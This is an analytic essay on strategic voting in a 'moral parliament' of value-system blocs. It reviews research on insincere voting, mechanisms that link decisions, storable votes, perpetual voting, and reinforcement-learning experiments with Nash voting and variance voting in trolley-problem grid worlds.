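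In some runs, one candidate was a well-liked second choice and another a poorly liked one. The well-liked candidate nearly always had the highest total welfare, but sincere plurality voting elected it only about a third of the time because first choices split evenly. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) reports that strategic voting raised this rate from about 35% to as much as 95%. Plurality did best when voters also knew something about how strongly others felt, and abandoned their favourite only for a second choice they liked reasonably well. Approval voting did well with both sincere and strategic voters, because even a sincere approval ballot carries some information about strength of feeling.

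Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, found a similar benefit for the Borda count, using 201 voters and 2,000 elections per setting. Here the benefit depended on the type of strategic voting. Raising a well-liked second choice to first place improved results in every setting, but burying a rival improved them only when some second choices were much better liked than others.

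These results depend on large numbers of voters who differ in how strongly they feel and in what they expect. Kira has only four blocs, and each votes as a unit. Her delegates may also know one another's rankings, in which case how strongly they feel no longer affects how they vote. Suppose Vertebrate Welfare values the linguine at 1, the curry at 0.1 and the pie at 0. If it knows that its votes will decide between the curry and the pie, it will vote for the curry, just as it would if it valued the curry at 0.9.

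On the values used earlier (1 for each bloc's favourite, 0 for its last choice), the total weighted by seats would then fall from 0.40 with the pie to 0.33 with the curry. If No Pork votes for the linguine instead, the total rises to 0.86. Both votes help the bloc that casts them, and it is impossible to tell from the ballots alone which one raises the total.

Lehtinen's work on votes taken in pairs also suggests that insincere voting can increase the total value of the outcome to voters. In an example from *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen, 2007), three voters choose between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z. Two of them value Y at 1, X at 0.9 and Z at 0. The third values X at 1, Z at 0.9 and Y at 0. Sincere voting elects Y, with a total value of 2. If everyone believes that X has a 90% chance of beating Z and Y only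 a 70% chance, the first two voters expect 0.81 from X and 0.7 from Y. They therefore vote for X, which wins with a total value of 2.8.

The improvement comes from a mistake by the two voters, who gave up their favourite for nothing because Y would certainly have beaten Z. With full information they would have kept it. In the simulations that follow, with 201 voters and 10,000 votes per setting, strategic voting raised average welfare in almost every setting, but the gain was smaller when voters had complete information. Better-informed delegates might therefore produce less of the benefit that Lehtinen describes.

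### When only some voters are strategic

All of this assumes that everyone votes strategically. In *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, Lehtinen (2010) reran the model with only some groups voting strategically, using 2,000 voters and 1,000 elections per setting. Under plurality, the results were sometimes much worse, and Lehtinen calls one case a catastrophe. In that case, everyone voted strategically except those who ranked the best candidate second, so that candidate lost strategic votes and gained none. But when the strategic groups made the result worse, they mostly hurt themselves, for instance by abandoning a favourite who could have won.

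Approval voting gave the opposite result. When only one candidate's supporters were strategic, they withheld their second approvals while everyone else still gave theirs. Their candidate then often won, which was worse for the electorate as a whole. Lehtinen concludes that differences in how readily voters strategise are an argument against approval voting, but not a decisive one, because strategic voters may not be concentrated in particular groups.

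In a parliament of blocs, strategic voters would be clustered by bloc, because each bloc either votes strategically as a whole or does not. Lehtinen's reassuring finding about plurality may not carry over either, since Vertebrate Welfare's vote for a curry it barely likes benefits the bloc but lowers total utility. Lehtinen also varied only voters' willingness to vote strategically, and left differences in skill for later work.

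Ianovski and colleagues studied a setting closer to a small parliament with one skilled bloc. In their main experiments, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates, and one voter knew every ballot and cast the vote that served it best. They compared 15 rules that award points by rank, using 10,000 preference profiles for each combination of settings. The manipulator usually lowered welfare, whether measured by the average voter's ranking of the winner, the unhappiest voter's ranking, or a mixture of the two. Rules that mainly penalise low rankings, which are meant to protect the unhappiest voter, lost the most. Plurality was among the few rules whose results consistently improved, but its results were still the worst overall.

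They also describe a model by Chen and Yang of open primaries, where supporters of one party can vote on the other party's candidate. The outcome was worst when only the outsiders voted strategically and best when everyone did, because the party's own voters then moved to a more moderate candidate to counter the outsiders. Lehtinen's simulations and this model suggest that, at least under plurality, one strategic bloc is a greater risk to a parliament's decisions than four. This doesn't always hold, since in the Borda vote between Relief and Learning the stadium had a chance only when both blocs were strategic.

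### Worse by what standard?

In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, a master's thesis reviewing this debate, Laiho (2026) concludes that anyone who argues against a voting rule because it can be manipulated should state what harm they have in mind. In a moral parliament, where seats represent credence in moral views, the harm from insincere voting depends on what one thinks the parliament is for.

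The parliament could be a way of calculating what the views jointly recommend. Newberry and Ord use approval voting and score voting in this way to restate two rival approaches to moral uncertainty, and their ban on strategic voting is then essential. If the sincere count defines the right answer, an insincere ballot can only leave the result unchanged or make it wrong. Without a limit on scores, Animal Welfare's delegates could give the lentil curry a million and win with ten seats. Views with tiny credences could then dominate again, which the parliament was supposed to prevent.

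If the parliament uses plurality, however, insincere votes can move it towards these answers. Following one's favourite theory selects the pie, as sincere plurality does. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%, and it wins if No Pork votes insincerely. Newberry and Ord think that maximising the credence-weighted score would plausibly favour the curry, which wins if Vertebrate Welfare votes insincerely instead. Each of these insincere votes makes the decision better by one standard and worse by another.

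Lehtinen's standard, total value across voters, is close to the credence-weighted score, so it also needs a common unit, which moral theories lack. For human voters, Lehtinen limits how far their scales may differ, on the principle of one person, one vote, and checks that the results hold when some scales are stretched and others shrunk. No Pork's vote for the linguine passes a check of this kind, because Human Welfare's scale would have to be almost seven times as wide as everyone else's before replacing the pie with the linguine lowered the total. But an absolute ban on pork may not fit on any such scale, and nobody has shown that "one person, one vote" applies to moral theories.

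Newberry and Ord's parliament is meant to reach compromises by bargaining, so many of its ballots are insincere by design. On this view, No Pork's vote for the linguine is the kind of concession the parliament is supposed to produce, and the vote that ranks a stadium above a school is harmful because it destroys a compromise both blocs could have accepted.

Proportional influence is harder to protect. Sincere plurality voting fails to provide it, since a bloc with 40 seats decides the dinner. No Pork's insincere vote gives some influence back to the other 60. But a bloc of 34 that beats a bloc of 66 by burying has gained power that its credence doesn't justify, because skill at predicting ballots isn't evidence that a moral view is correct. A builder could narrow the gap in strategic skill by running every delegate on the same model with the same computing budget. Some value systems would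 probably still be easier to exploit. For example, a delegate for an absolute prohibition is easy to predict, so the other blocs can plan around it.

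## Can a rule that links many decisions make honesty pay?

A bloc that votes on a single question has every reason to exaggerate how much it cares, because it loses nothing by doing so. A standing parliament can change this by counting many decisions together and limiting how often a bloc may call an issue important.

### Rationing strong claims

Suppose two blocs with 50 seats each disagree on every issue. On each issue, a bloc cares either strongly, so that winning is worth 3 to it, or weakly, so that winning is worth 1. Losing is worth 0. Each bloc is equally likely to care strongly or weakly, regardless of how strongly the other cares. Both blocs say how strongly they care, the stronger claim wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

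If both blocs are honest, each wins three quarters of the issues it cares about strongly and one quarter of the rest, and averages 1.25 per issue. A bloc that always claims "strong" against an honest rival wins three quarters of all issues and averages 1.50. But the rival has the same incentive, and if both always claim "strong", a coin toss decides every issue and each averages 1.00.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how to remove the temptation to misreport. The builder collects many similar issues and works out how often each bloc can be expected to care strongly, which is half the time here. Each bloc reports on every issue, but it must use each kind of report exactly as often as expected. The builder then applies the original rule to each issue as if all the reports were true.

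A bloc can no longer claim "strong" everywhere, so it can lie only by moving its strong claims to the wrong issues. Suppose a bloc cares strongly about one issue, worth 3 to it, and weakly about another, worth 1. If it reports truthfully, it wins the first with probability three quarters and the second with probability one quarter, for an expected total of 2.5. If it swaps the two reports, the expected total is 1.5.

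The ration forces some lies, because a bloc rarely cares strongly about exactly half the issues. With two linked issues, a bloc that cares strongly about both must call one weak. The table shows how this problem shrinks as more issues are linked, assuming both blocs lie only as often as they must.

| Issues linked | Reports that the ration makes false, on average | Average payoff per issue |
|---|---|---|
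| 2 | 25% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 9% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 4% | 1.23 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.25 |

Linking just two issues recovers half of what the blocs lose when both exaggerate. Jackson and Sonnenschein's extended version (2004) has a similar result for two voters who sometimes agree. When they disagree and one cares more, separate votes pick the wrong side half the time, and linking two decisions cuts this to a quarter.

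### The theorem and its correction

The general result starts from a target rule, the rule the builder would use if everyone's preferences were visible. The target must be efficient on average, meaning no other rule could raise one participant's expected payoff without lowering someone else's. The rule "the stronger claim wins" meets this condition.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that linking many decisions gives an equilibrium in which everyone reports almost truthfully. As the number of linked decisions grows, the chance that any given decision departs from the target shrinks to zero. All other equilibria give participants nearly the same payoffs. A participant who reports as truthfully as the ration allows can expect nearly its target payoff whatever the others do, and a coalition that lies together gains almost nothing.

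The target has to be efficient because efficiency ensures that a bloc can't gain by swapping its reports. Suppose a bloc could gain by regularly claiming "strong" where it cared weakly and "weak" where it cared strongly. The ration fixes how often it makes each claim, so the other blocs would face the same mix of reports as before and lose nothing. A rule with the swap built in would then help that bloc without hurting the others, so the target would not have been efficient.

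The mechanism also suits moral theories in that it needs no common unit across blocs. It only compares how much a bloc cares about one issue with how much the same bloc cares about another. But the builder still has to choose a target, and that choice determines how much influence each bloc has.

The original theorem was slightly too strong in describing an equilibrium where participants lie on as few decisions as the ration permits. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with one participant, three decisions and three kinds of preference. In terms of dinners, suppose a diner wants pie on the first two evenings and linguine on the third, but the ration requires one request each for pie, linguine and curry. Asking for pie, curry and linguine, in that order, takes only one lie. But if the diner finds curry a terrible substitute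 for pie and a tolerable one for linguine, they will ask for pie, linguine and curry, even though that takes two lies.

With more than three kinds of preference, one false report can lead to a longer chain of them. Ball and colleagues proved that the number of lies is at most the unavoidable number multiplied by one less than the number of kinds. This multiplier doesn't grow with the number of decisions, so the share of false reports still shrinks to zero as decisions are added, and the theorem's other conclusions stand. With only "strong" and "weak", the multiplier is one, so there are no lies beyond the unavoidable ones.

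### How this fits Gibbard's theorem

The linking mechanism makes honesty approximately best only in equilibrium, given what each bloc believes about the others. This doesn't conflict with Gibbard's theorem, which concerns strategies that are best whatever the others do.

The example with two levels does not show this, because a strong claim there raises a bloc's chance of winning by one half whatever its rival says. The bloc should therefore always use its strong claims on the issues it cares about most. This strategy is always best only because the bloc's payoffs add up across issues, which Gibbard's theorem does not assume.

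With three labels, whether a bloc does best by being honest depends on what it believes about its rival, even when payoffs add up across issues. Suppose a bloc values winning issues A, B and C at 4, 3 and 2, and must label one issue "strong", one "medium" and one "weak". The truthful labels are A strong, B medium and C weak. If the bloc has no idea how its rival will label the issues, these labels are worth about 5.2 on average. But if it knows that the rival will use the same labels, all three issues are decided by coin toss, and the truthful labels are worth 4.5. Calling A weak, B strong and C medium would lose A but win B and C, for a total of 5.

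Jackson and Sonnenschein's guarantee for truthful participants is consistent with this, because a bloc that reports truthfully gets nearly its target payoff on average but might have got more by lying.

### A floor that holds against collusion

The builder of Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism must know in advance how often each participant will hold each preference. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) drops this requirement. Participants describe the pattern their own preferences follow, and the mechanism then runs on those descriptions. Each participant has a strategy that guarantees a fixed expected payoff, even if all the others collude against that participant and lie about their own patterns.

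The version without money keeps virtual accounts between every pair of participants. Each report changes what the others can expect to get, and the mechanism records the change as a virtual payment. If a participant overdraws one of its accounts, the mechanism ignores its reports from then on. An honest participant's payments average out to zero, so it is unlikely to overdraw an account, but one that keeps exaggerating will.

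The protection comes at a price. Over T decisions, a participant with weight α (its share of influence, with all the shares adding up to one) can secure its target payoff minus

√T · ln(T/α) · s + r · exp(c²/2α²).

r is the difference between the highest and lowest values the participant can place on a single decision, s measures how much the others' reports can hurt it, and c measures how much its own reports can affect them. If preferences are independent from one decision to the next, c is 1 and s equals r. Because the first term grows more slowly than T and the second doesn't grow at all, the loss per decision approaches zero as T grows.

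In Csóka's example, three participants compete for a single item in each round. The participant whose values range evenly from 2 to 14 can secure 3⅔ per round, minus a total loss of about 10.26 · √T · ln T + 13.25 over T rounds. This guaranteed minimum is negative until about 250 rounds. It reaches about 74% of 3⅔ per round after 10,000 rounds and 96% after a million.

The general formula gives small blocs a far weaker guarantee. If weights followed the seats in Kira's parliament and decisions were independent, the second term would be a loss equal to the full stake of about 23 decisions for Human Welfare, 259 for Vertebrate Welfare and 268,000 for No Pork. For Animal Welfare, with a tenth of the seats, it would be about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would be useless to the bloc that most needs protection from the others. Csóka describes the losses without money as far from optimal, and conjectures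 that in the three-participant example they could grow only as fast as ln T.

Csóka also warns that the guarantee doesn't mean participants will report honestly. The truthful strategy is a fallback, and participants may choose another if they expect to do better with it. In every equilibrium, each of them must still get at least the guaranteed amount on average, which sets a minimum for the average total.

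### Votes that delegates can save

Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that participants know all their preferences before they report, but delegates in a standing parliament face decisions one at a time. In the two-level example this makes no difference, because a bloc that tells the truth until one of its rations runs out makes no more false reports than one that saw every issue in advance. With more than two levels, a bloc must judge whether today's issue is important enough to use a strong claim on.

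The economist Alessandra Casella devised storable votes for committees that take a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has one regular vote per decision and a limited stock of bonus votes to add whenever it likes, and the side with more votes wins. Unlike Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism, the scheme lets members decide how often to treat an issue as important.

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested the scheme on students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row, with one bonus vote per proposal. A computer gave each student a value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and the student earned its absolute value if a positively valued proposal passed or a negatively valued one failed.

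Finding the best strategy is hard because it depends on how many votes everybody has left. The students seldom found it, but nearly all cast more votes when they cared more, and that was enough to capture 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting. Casella and colleagues also measured how much of the possible earnings above chance each group obtained. Storable votes raised this share by 38 points for pairs and 4 points for groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points for groups of three. Majority voting already works well in a group of three, and under storable votes a member who has saved more votes than the others can overrule the other two on the last decision without caring more about it.

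The experiment could not show whether people would vote for the side they opposed, because the software did not allow it. In theory they have no reason to, because their preferences in each vote are independent of earlier ones, so a false vote can't mislead anyone about later preferences. This assumption doesn't fit delegates whose value systems hold the same views from one sitting to the next. Such a delegate might oppose a motion it liked in order to look hostile to similar ones later.

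*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) came closer to a parliament of blocs by studying a majority and a minority that disagree on every proposal. In its opening example, 55 people oppose 45 on three issues. Each member of the majority values the issues at 3, 2 and 1, and each member of the minority values them at 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule the minority always loses, and it can't trade votes because the majority already wins every issue.

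Suppose each person has three votes to spread over the three issues. If the minority puts all 135 of its votes on the third issue and the majority puts 55 on each, the minority wins the third. Total value across the 100 people rises from 330 to 410. But a majority that foresees this can win all three issues by putting 136 votes on the third and splitting its remaining 29 between the other two, where the minority has no votes.

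In the model, everyone knows which side each group takes, but before each vote, each group privately learns how much it cares about that decision. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. In the experiments, the minority's win rate and total payoffs were both close to the theory's predictions. Mistakes hurt the minority more than the majority, though, because the majority usually wins anyway.

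### Extra weight for past losers

Another way to link decisions is to give more weight to voters who have been losing. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, studied such rules, which use past decisions to identify dissatisfied voters. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a simple class in which a voter's weight depends on how many decisions have gone against them, and the option with the greatest total weight wins.

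In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) suggest applying this approach to Bostrom's moral parliament, since bargaining between theories is hard to specify precisely. Their rules aim to give a group that agrees in every round about the same share of the decisions as it has of the voters. If Kira's delegates voted on the same dinner options for ten evenings and each approved only its favourite, she would eat the pie on four evenings, the linguine on three and the curry on three, so the minorities would get their share without a random draw.

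These rules reward a bloc for hiding its support for an option that would win anyway. Suppose a rule divides each voter's weight by one plus the number of past winners that voter approved. On Monday, all 100 delegates would be happy with vegetable soup. On Tuesday, they choose between the pie, the linguine and the curry, and each approves only its favourite. If everyone approves the soup on Monday, every delegate's weight falls to one half, and the pie wins on Tuesday with a weighted total of 20, against 15 each for the linguine and the curry. But if the 30 delegates of Vertebrate Welfare, who favour the linguine, pretend on Monday to want something else, the soup still wins with 70 approvals. They then vote at full weight on Tuesday, and the linguine beats the pie by 30 to 20.

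Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding, which they define as falsely opposing an option that wins anyway. They studied two broad families of rules meant to share satisfaction across issues. Free-riding can benefit a voter under every rule in both families except the one that ignores earlier decisions and picks the most approved option each time. The families include Proportional Approval Voting, one of the three rules that Chandak and colleagues recommend.

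The trick can fail if several blocs try it together. If Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare both pretend to dislike the soup and name different dishes, only 30 delegates still approve the soup. The soup then loses to the dish Human Welfare named, which its 40 delegates only pretended to want.

When issues are decided in sequence, free-riding can also hurt a voter who tries it alone. The extra weight may win an early decision but lose several later ones. For many of these rules, working out in advance whether free-riding will help is NP-hard when there are many issues, and it requires knowing how everyone will vote on all of them. Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. Among the cases where free-riding on one issue changed how many decisions went the voter's way, it left the voter worse off in 3.7% under the sequential form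 of Proportional Approval Voting, and in 17.2% under a rule that always favours the least satisfied voters.

They conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it looks. But a 3.7% risk seems a weak deterrent for a delegate that can run the same simulation. They add that members of a small group may notice a free-rider, but that would matter only if the other delegates acted on it.

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on answers that people in many countries had given about moral dilemmas. They trained one model per country to predict its people's answers and let the models vote. Their rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. The models only reported their predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how proportional rules work when voters might pretend to lose.

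### Blocs whose values do not change

The linking theorem assumes that a participant's preferences are like repeated draws from a known distribution, independent across issues and across participants. These assumptions don't fit moral theories well.

The builder has to know how often each bloc should care strongly, and nobody keeps records of this for moral views. Suppose one of the two equal blocs cares strongly about 80% of issues and the other about 20%, but the builder lets each claim "strong" on half. Even if both are as truthful as this quota allows, each must misreport how strongly it feels on 30% of issues. Together they get 2.20 per issue, compared with 2.68 if everyone's feelings were visible and 2.00 from tossing a coin.

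Asking the blocs for their frequencies brings back the original problem, because each would gain by saying it cares strongly about everything. Csóka's mechanism uses reported frequencies, but it relies on virtual accounts and on guarantees that mean little for small blocs.

Storable votes avoid the question by giving everyone the same budget, and so do the "karma" schemes in Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. In these schemes, randomly paired people from a large population bid points for something, such as the right of way at a junction, and earn points by giving way. With equal budgets, a bloc needs to know only its own priorities. But a view that has a stake in few decisions gets as much influence as one that has a stake in many. Since moral theories have no common unit, that may be as fair as any other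 arrangement.

Moral views also persist and tie issues together. A bloc that cares about animals will probably care strongly about every motion on farming, fishing and medical testing. Suppose 100 issues fall into ten topics, and a bloc feels equally strongly about everything within a topic. Its strong feelings then come in blocks of ten, so the ration forces it to misreport about 12 of the 100 issues on average, compared with 4 if the issues were independent. Linking 100 such issues works no better than linking ten independent ones.

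In Csóka's formula, persistent preferences raise both s and c. If preferences change by a random process with a memory, c is 1/γ², where γ shrinks as the memory gets longer. When γ is one half, the second loss term for Human Welfare, the largest bloc, rises from the stake of about 23 decisions to the stake of about 5 × 10²¹ decisions. If preferences never change, γ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

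Stakes also tend to rise for several blocs at once. Almost any value system gives great weight to a decision about a dangerous technology and little to one about office furniture. In the three-level example, a bloc that values issues A, B and C at 4, 3 and 2 can expect a rival with the same priorities to label them honestly as strong, medium and weak. The bloc then does better to label A weak, B strong and C medium. Blocs with different priorities may also be easy to predict, since anyone can read what a religious ethic or a version of utilitarianism holds most important. Predictable blocs are vulnerable in the same way as the minority that puts all its votes on one issue.

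A fixed set of delegates helps in one way. Elokda and colleagues point out that if the same participants keep meeting and the way their needs change is public, false reports will eventually show up as a mismatch between claimed and expected needs. A standing parliament meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if someone can say what an honest delegate's record should look like.

Rationing strong claims works worst for absolute prohibitions. If pork came up on more evenings than No Pork had strong claims to use, its delegates would have to declare on some evenings that eating pork mattered little, which is false on their own view. The builder could exempt prohibitions from the ration, but then every bloc would gain by presenting its preferences as prohibitions.

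## What did trained agents do when they had to spend a voting budget?

Saving votes helps a delegate only if it learns when to spend them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested whether software could learn this through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Two delegates voted on every move a single agent made on a small grid. One delegate represented utilitarianism and the other deontology, the family of views that judge actions by rules.

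In this small 2021 study, the delegates were tiny neural networks, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. When a run never settled, they picked the snapshot they judged most representative of the stable result. The experiments therefore show what kinds of behaviour can arise, but give little evidence of how often they would.

### How Nash voting works

The grid worlds are versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley heads for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where one person stands. Each theory scores the two outcomes.

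| Theory | Divert the trolley (one person harmed) | Do nothing (X people harmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while this version of deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. When Ecoffet and Lehman weighted each theory's scores by credence and added them, multiplying deontology's scores by ten changed the agent's choices, even though the moral view was the same.

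Nash voting avoids comparing the scores. At each step, each delegate casts a vote of any size for or against each possible move. The program multiplies each vote by the credence of that delegate's theory, and the agent makes the move with the highest total. Each vote uses up an equal amount of the delegate's budget, which has to last for the whole episode (one run through the scenario). The delegates train against each other, each trying to maximize its own theory's total score.

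In the slides for a talk on the paper, Lehman and Ecoffet work through one vote. A delegate with 20% credence votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for the switch, using 3 of the 3.5 left in its budget. The other delegate, with 80% credence, votes −0.5 and 1 on the same options, using 1.5 of its remaining 2.1. The weighted totals are −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for the switch, so the agent heads for the switch.

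All theories get the same budget, and credence affects only the weight of their votes. Giving more credible theories bigger budgets instead can reward splitting a theory in two. In some voting schemes, for example, casting a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. Utilitarianism with a budget of 0.6 can then cast a vote of 0.77, and deontology with a budget of 0.4 can cast 0.63. If the designer divides deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, they can cast 0.89 between them and win.

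### Three findings

When each episode contained one trolley problem, the theory with more credence won, regardless of the number of people on the track (X). A delegate facing a single dilemma has no reason to save votes, so both delegates spent their whole budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman had hoped that the outcome would also depend on the stakes. Utilitarianism has almost nothing at stake when X is barely above 1, so it should need a high credence to prevail, while a low credence should be enough when X is very large.

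If the delegates vote only once on the dilemma, the theory with less credence cannot win. Suppose utilitarianism has 51% credence and its delegate spends its whole budget of 1 on diverting the trolley. That option then leads by 0.51. Deontology's delegate can vote against it or for the alternative, but either way it can close the gap by only 0.49.

At Kira's dinner no bloc has a majority, so the result is less predictable. If every bloc spends its budget on its favourite, the count is again 40 for the pie and 30 each for the curry and the linguine. But No Pork, which has 20 of the 100 seats, could spend its budget voting against the pie instead. The pie would then fall from 40 to 20, the curry would fall from 30 to Animal Welfare's 10, and the linguine would win with 30.

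In the second experiment, each episode contained two trolley problems, and the budgets did not refill between them. The delegates knew X, the number of people on the track, for the first problem, but the program drew a new X for the second. The agent's choice in the first problem now depended somewhat on X, because the delegates saved votes when little was at stake. X ranged evenly from 1 to 10, so winning the second problem was worth 4.5 on average to utilitarianism, while winning a first problem with two people on the track was worth only 1. Training was unstable and the boundary between the two choices was ragged, but the delegates still showed the kind of saving that storable votes are meant to encourage.

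The third experiment, the double trolley problem, added a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but when X is large it achieves most of what matters under utilitarianism and avoids the worst outcome under deontology. Apart from a few minor artefacts, the agent never chose it. Instead, it always chose the option ranked first by the theory with slightly more credence.

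Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the delegates without fixed opponents, randomly assigning each delegate one of the three theories in the table in each training episode. Altered deontology isn't a serious moral view, and they included it only to make the delegates uncertain about their opponents. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

### Why they blame tactical voting

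Ecoffet and Lehman attribute both failures to tactical voting, their term for strategic voting. A delegate that only slightly prefers one option may put its whole budget behind that option, so its votes don't show how strong its preference is. They also think the delegates knew their opponents too well, since a delegate with enough credence could counter a known rival perfectly.

The first part of this explanation is convincing, the second less so. If one vote settled everything, the larger theory's delegate could spend its whole budget on its favourite and win without knowing anything about its opponent. Knowledge of the opponent should matter only because a delegate needs several moves to carry out a plan, and so must guess where its rival will spend. Training with unknown opponents was also unstable, and some delegates may have compromised only because they had not finished learning.

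### Computing the votes instead

If the trouble comes from delegates choosing their votes, one remedy is to take the choice away. In variance voting, each delegate learns only to predict how well its theory will fare after each possible action. The program converts these predictions into votes and picks the action a with the highest total in the current state s:

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score expected under that theory if the agent takes action a now and then follows the parliament's joint decisions. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over all actions in that state. σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ typically varies between actions. To compute it, the program takes the variance of Qᵢ across the actions in each state, averages this over the states the agent meets, and takes the square root. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies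 σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay the same.

Because σᵢ is an average over many states, a theory votes more strongly when a decision matters more to it than usual. If the program divided by the spread in the current decision alone, every theory's votes would be equally strong whenever there were two options, whatever the stakes.

The prediction also has to allow for losing later votes. In another scenario, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. Ecoffet and Lehman first trained the delegates with a standard method that assumes each will get its way from then on. Utilitarianism's delegate voted heavily for the lie because it expected to win the later vote on pushing the man. It was then often outvoted, so the agent had told a lie that served neither theory. When the delegates learned from what the agent actually went on to do, this mistake disappeared,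 apart from rare cases caused by unstable training.

Variance voting repaired both failures of Nash voting. In the classic problem, the agent diverted the trolley more readily as X grew, and in the double problem it often chose the compromise. A simplified calculation illustrates the pattern by treating each dilemma as one choice between final outcomes, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 as in training. In the double problem, σ is about 2.3 for utilitarianism and 1.7 for deontology. With ten people on the track, the agent takes the compromise whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 14% and 80%. With three people, the range narrows to between 57% and 80%.

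The method does not always settle on a decision. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two equally credible theories in which each choice changes the variances in favour of the other, so the agent switches back and forth forever. They suggest that an agent able to choose at random could settle on a 50–50 mixture, but they did not test this.

### The doomsday button

Variance voting also has a flaw that Nash voting did not show. Ecoffet and Lehman added a third option to the classic trolley problem, a "doomsday" event that harms a large number of people. Its score is −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so an agent following either theory would never choose it. Yet adding it changed the variance-voting agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases.

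The divisor σ causes this. In the simplified calculation, the doomsday option makes utilitarianism's σ about 54 times as large and deontology's only nine times as large, so utilitarianism's vote on the two realistic options shrinks about six times as much as deontology's. The table shows how much credence in utilitarianism the agent then needs to divert the trolley.

| People on the main track | Without the doomsday option | With it |
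|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if a third theory with a tiny credence favored doomsday, because the rule would no longer remove that option.

This flaw would be easy to exploit in a parliament where delegates may propose motions, as they can in Newberry and Ord's. Deontology's delegate could propose a catastrophe that both delegates oppose, purely to weaken utilitarianism's vote on everything else. Computing votes from a theory's values stops delegates from voting insincerely but not from manipulating the agenda.

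Under variance voting, the agent won't choose action B over action A if no theory prefers B and at least one prefers A. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting lacks this guarantee. The guarantee depends on using the same weights for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should vary with context, for example because theories that judge actions by their consequences assume that an agent can predict those consequences. They show that the agent may then choose an option that every theory scores lower than another. Suppose two theories score A at 3 and 9, and B at 2 and 8. If the first theory gets 90% of the weight when judging A but only 10% when judging B, then A totals 3.6 and B totals 7.4.

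### Draining a rival's budget

The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, but the voting budgets may allow another kind of manipulation. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a delegate could steer the agent into situations where a rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes. They did not test this.

In a standing parliament, another bloc could easily drain No Pork's votes by putting a pork dish on the menu every evening, even one it had little interest in eating. No Pork would have to spend votes each time or accept a result it thinks forbidden, and might have none left when a motion on pig farming came up. Every ballot could still be sincere. A delegate would learn this tactic only if it could influence which decisions arise and trained for long enough to see the benefit. Two short trolley problems gave it little opportunity to do so.

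### Later experiments

The closest later experiment replaces the budget with a reward penalty for bidding. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) trained a simulated robot to feed up to eight cats before they wandered off. Each cat had its own delegate, and the highest bidder controlled the robot for the next few steps. The penalty was proportional to the bid and applied only to the winner in one version and to every bidder in the other.

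Without the fine, all the delegates overbid and performance suffered. When the fine was too high, they stopped bidding. With a moderate fine, the robot's average score (requests met minus requests missed) was 72.5 when all the delegates were fined and 49.4 when only the winner was. A single network trained to serve all the cats scored −14.2 at best. The delegates also coped with 14 cats after training with only eight.

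This is good evidence that a penalty on bids can restrain exaggeration. But every cat's delegate had the same kind of goal and reward, so a one-point penalty meant the same to all of them, whereas utilitarianism and deontology share no such unit. The highest bid also wins even when many delegates with weaker claims want the opposite. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the robot may go to one urgent cat in a corner and neglect a group elsewhere.

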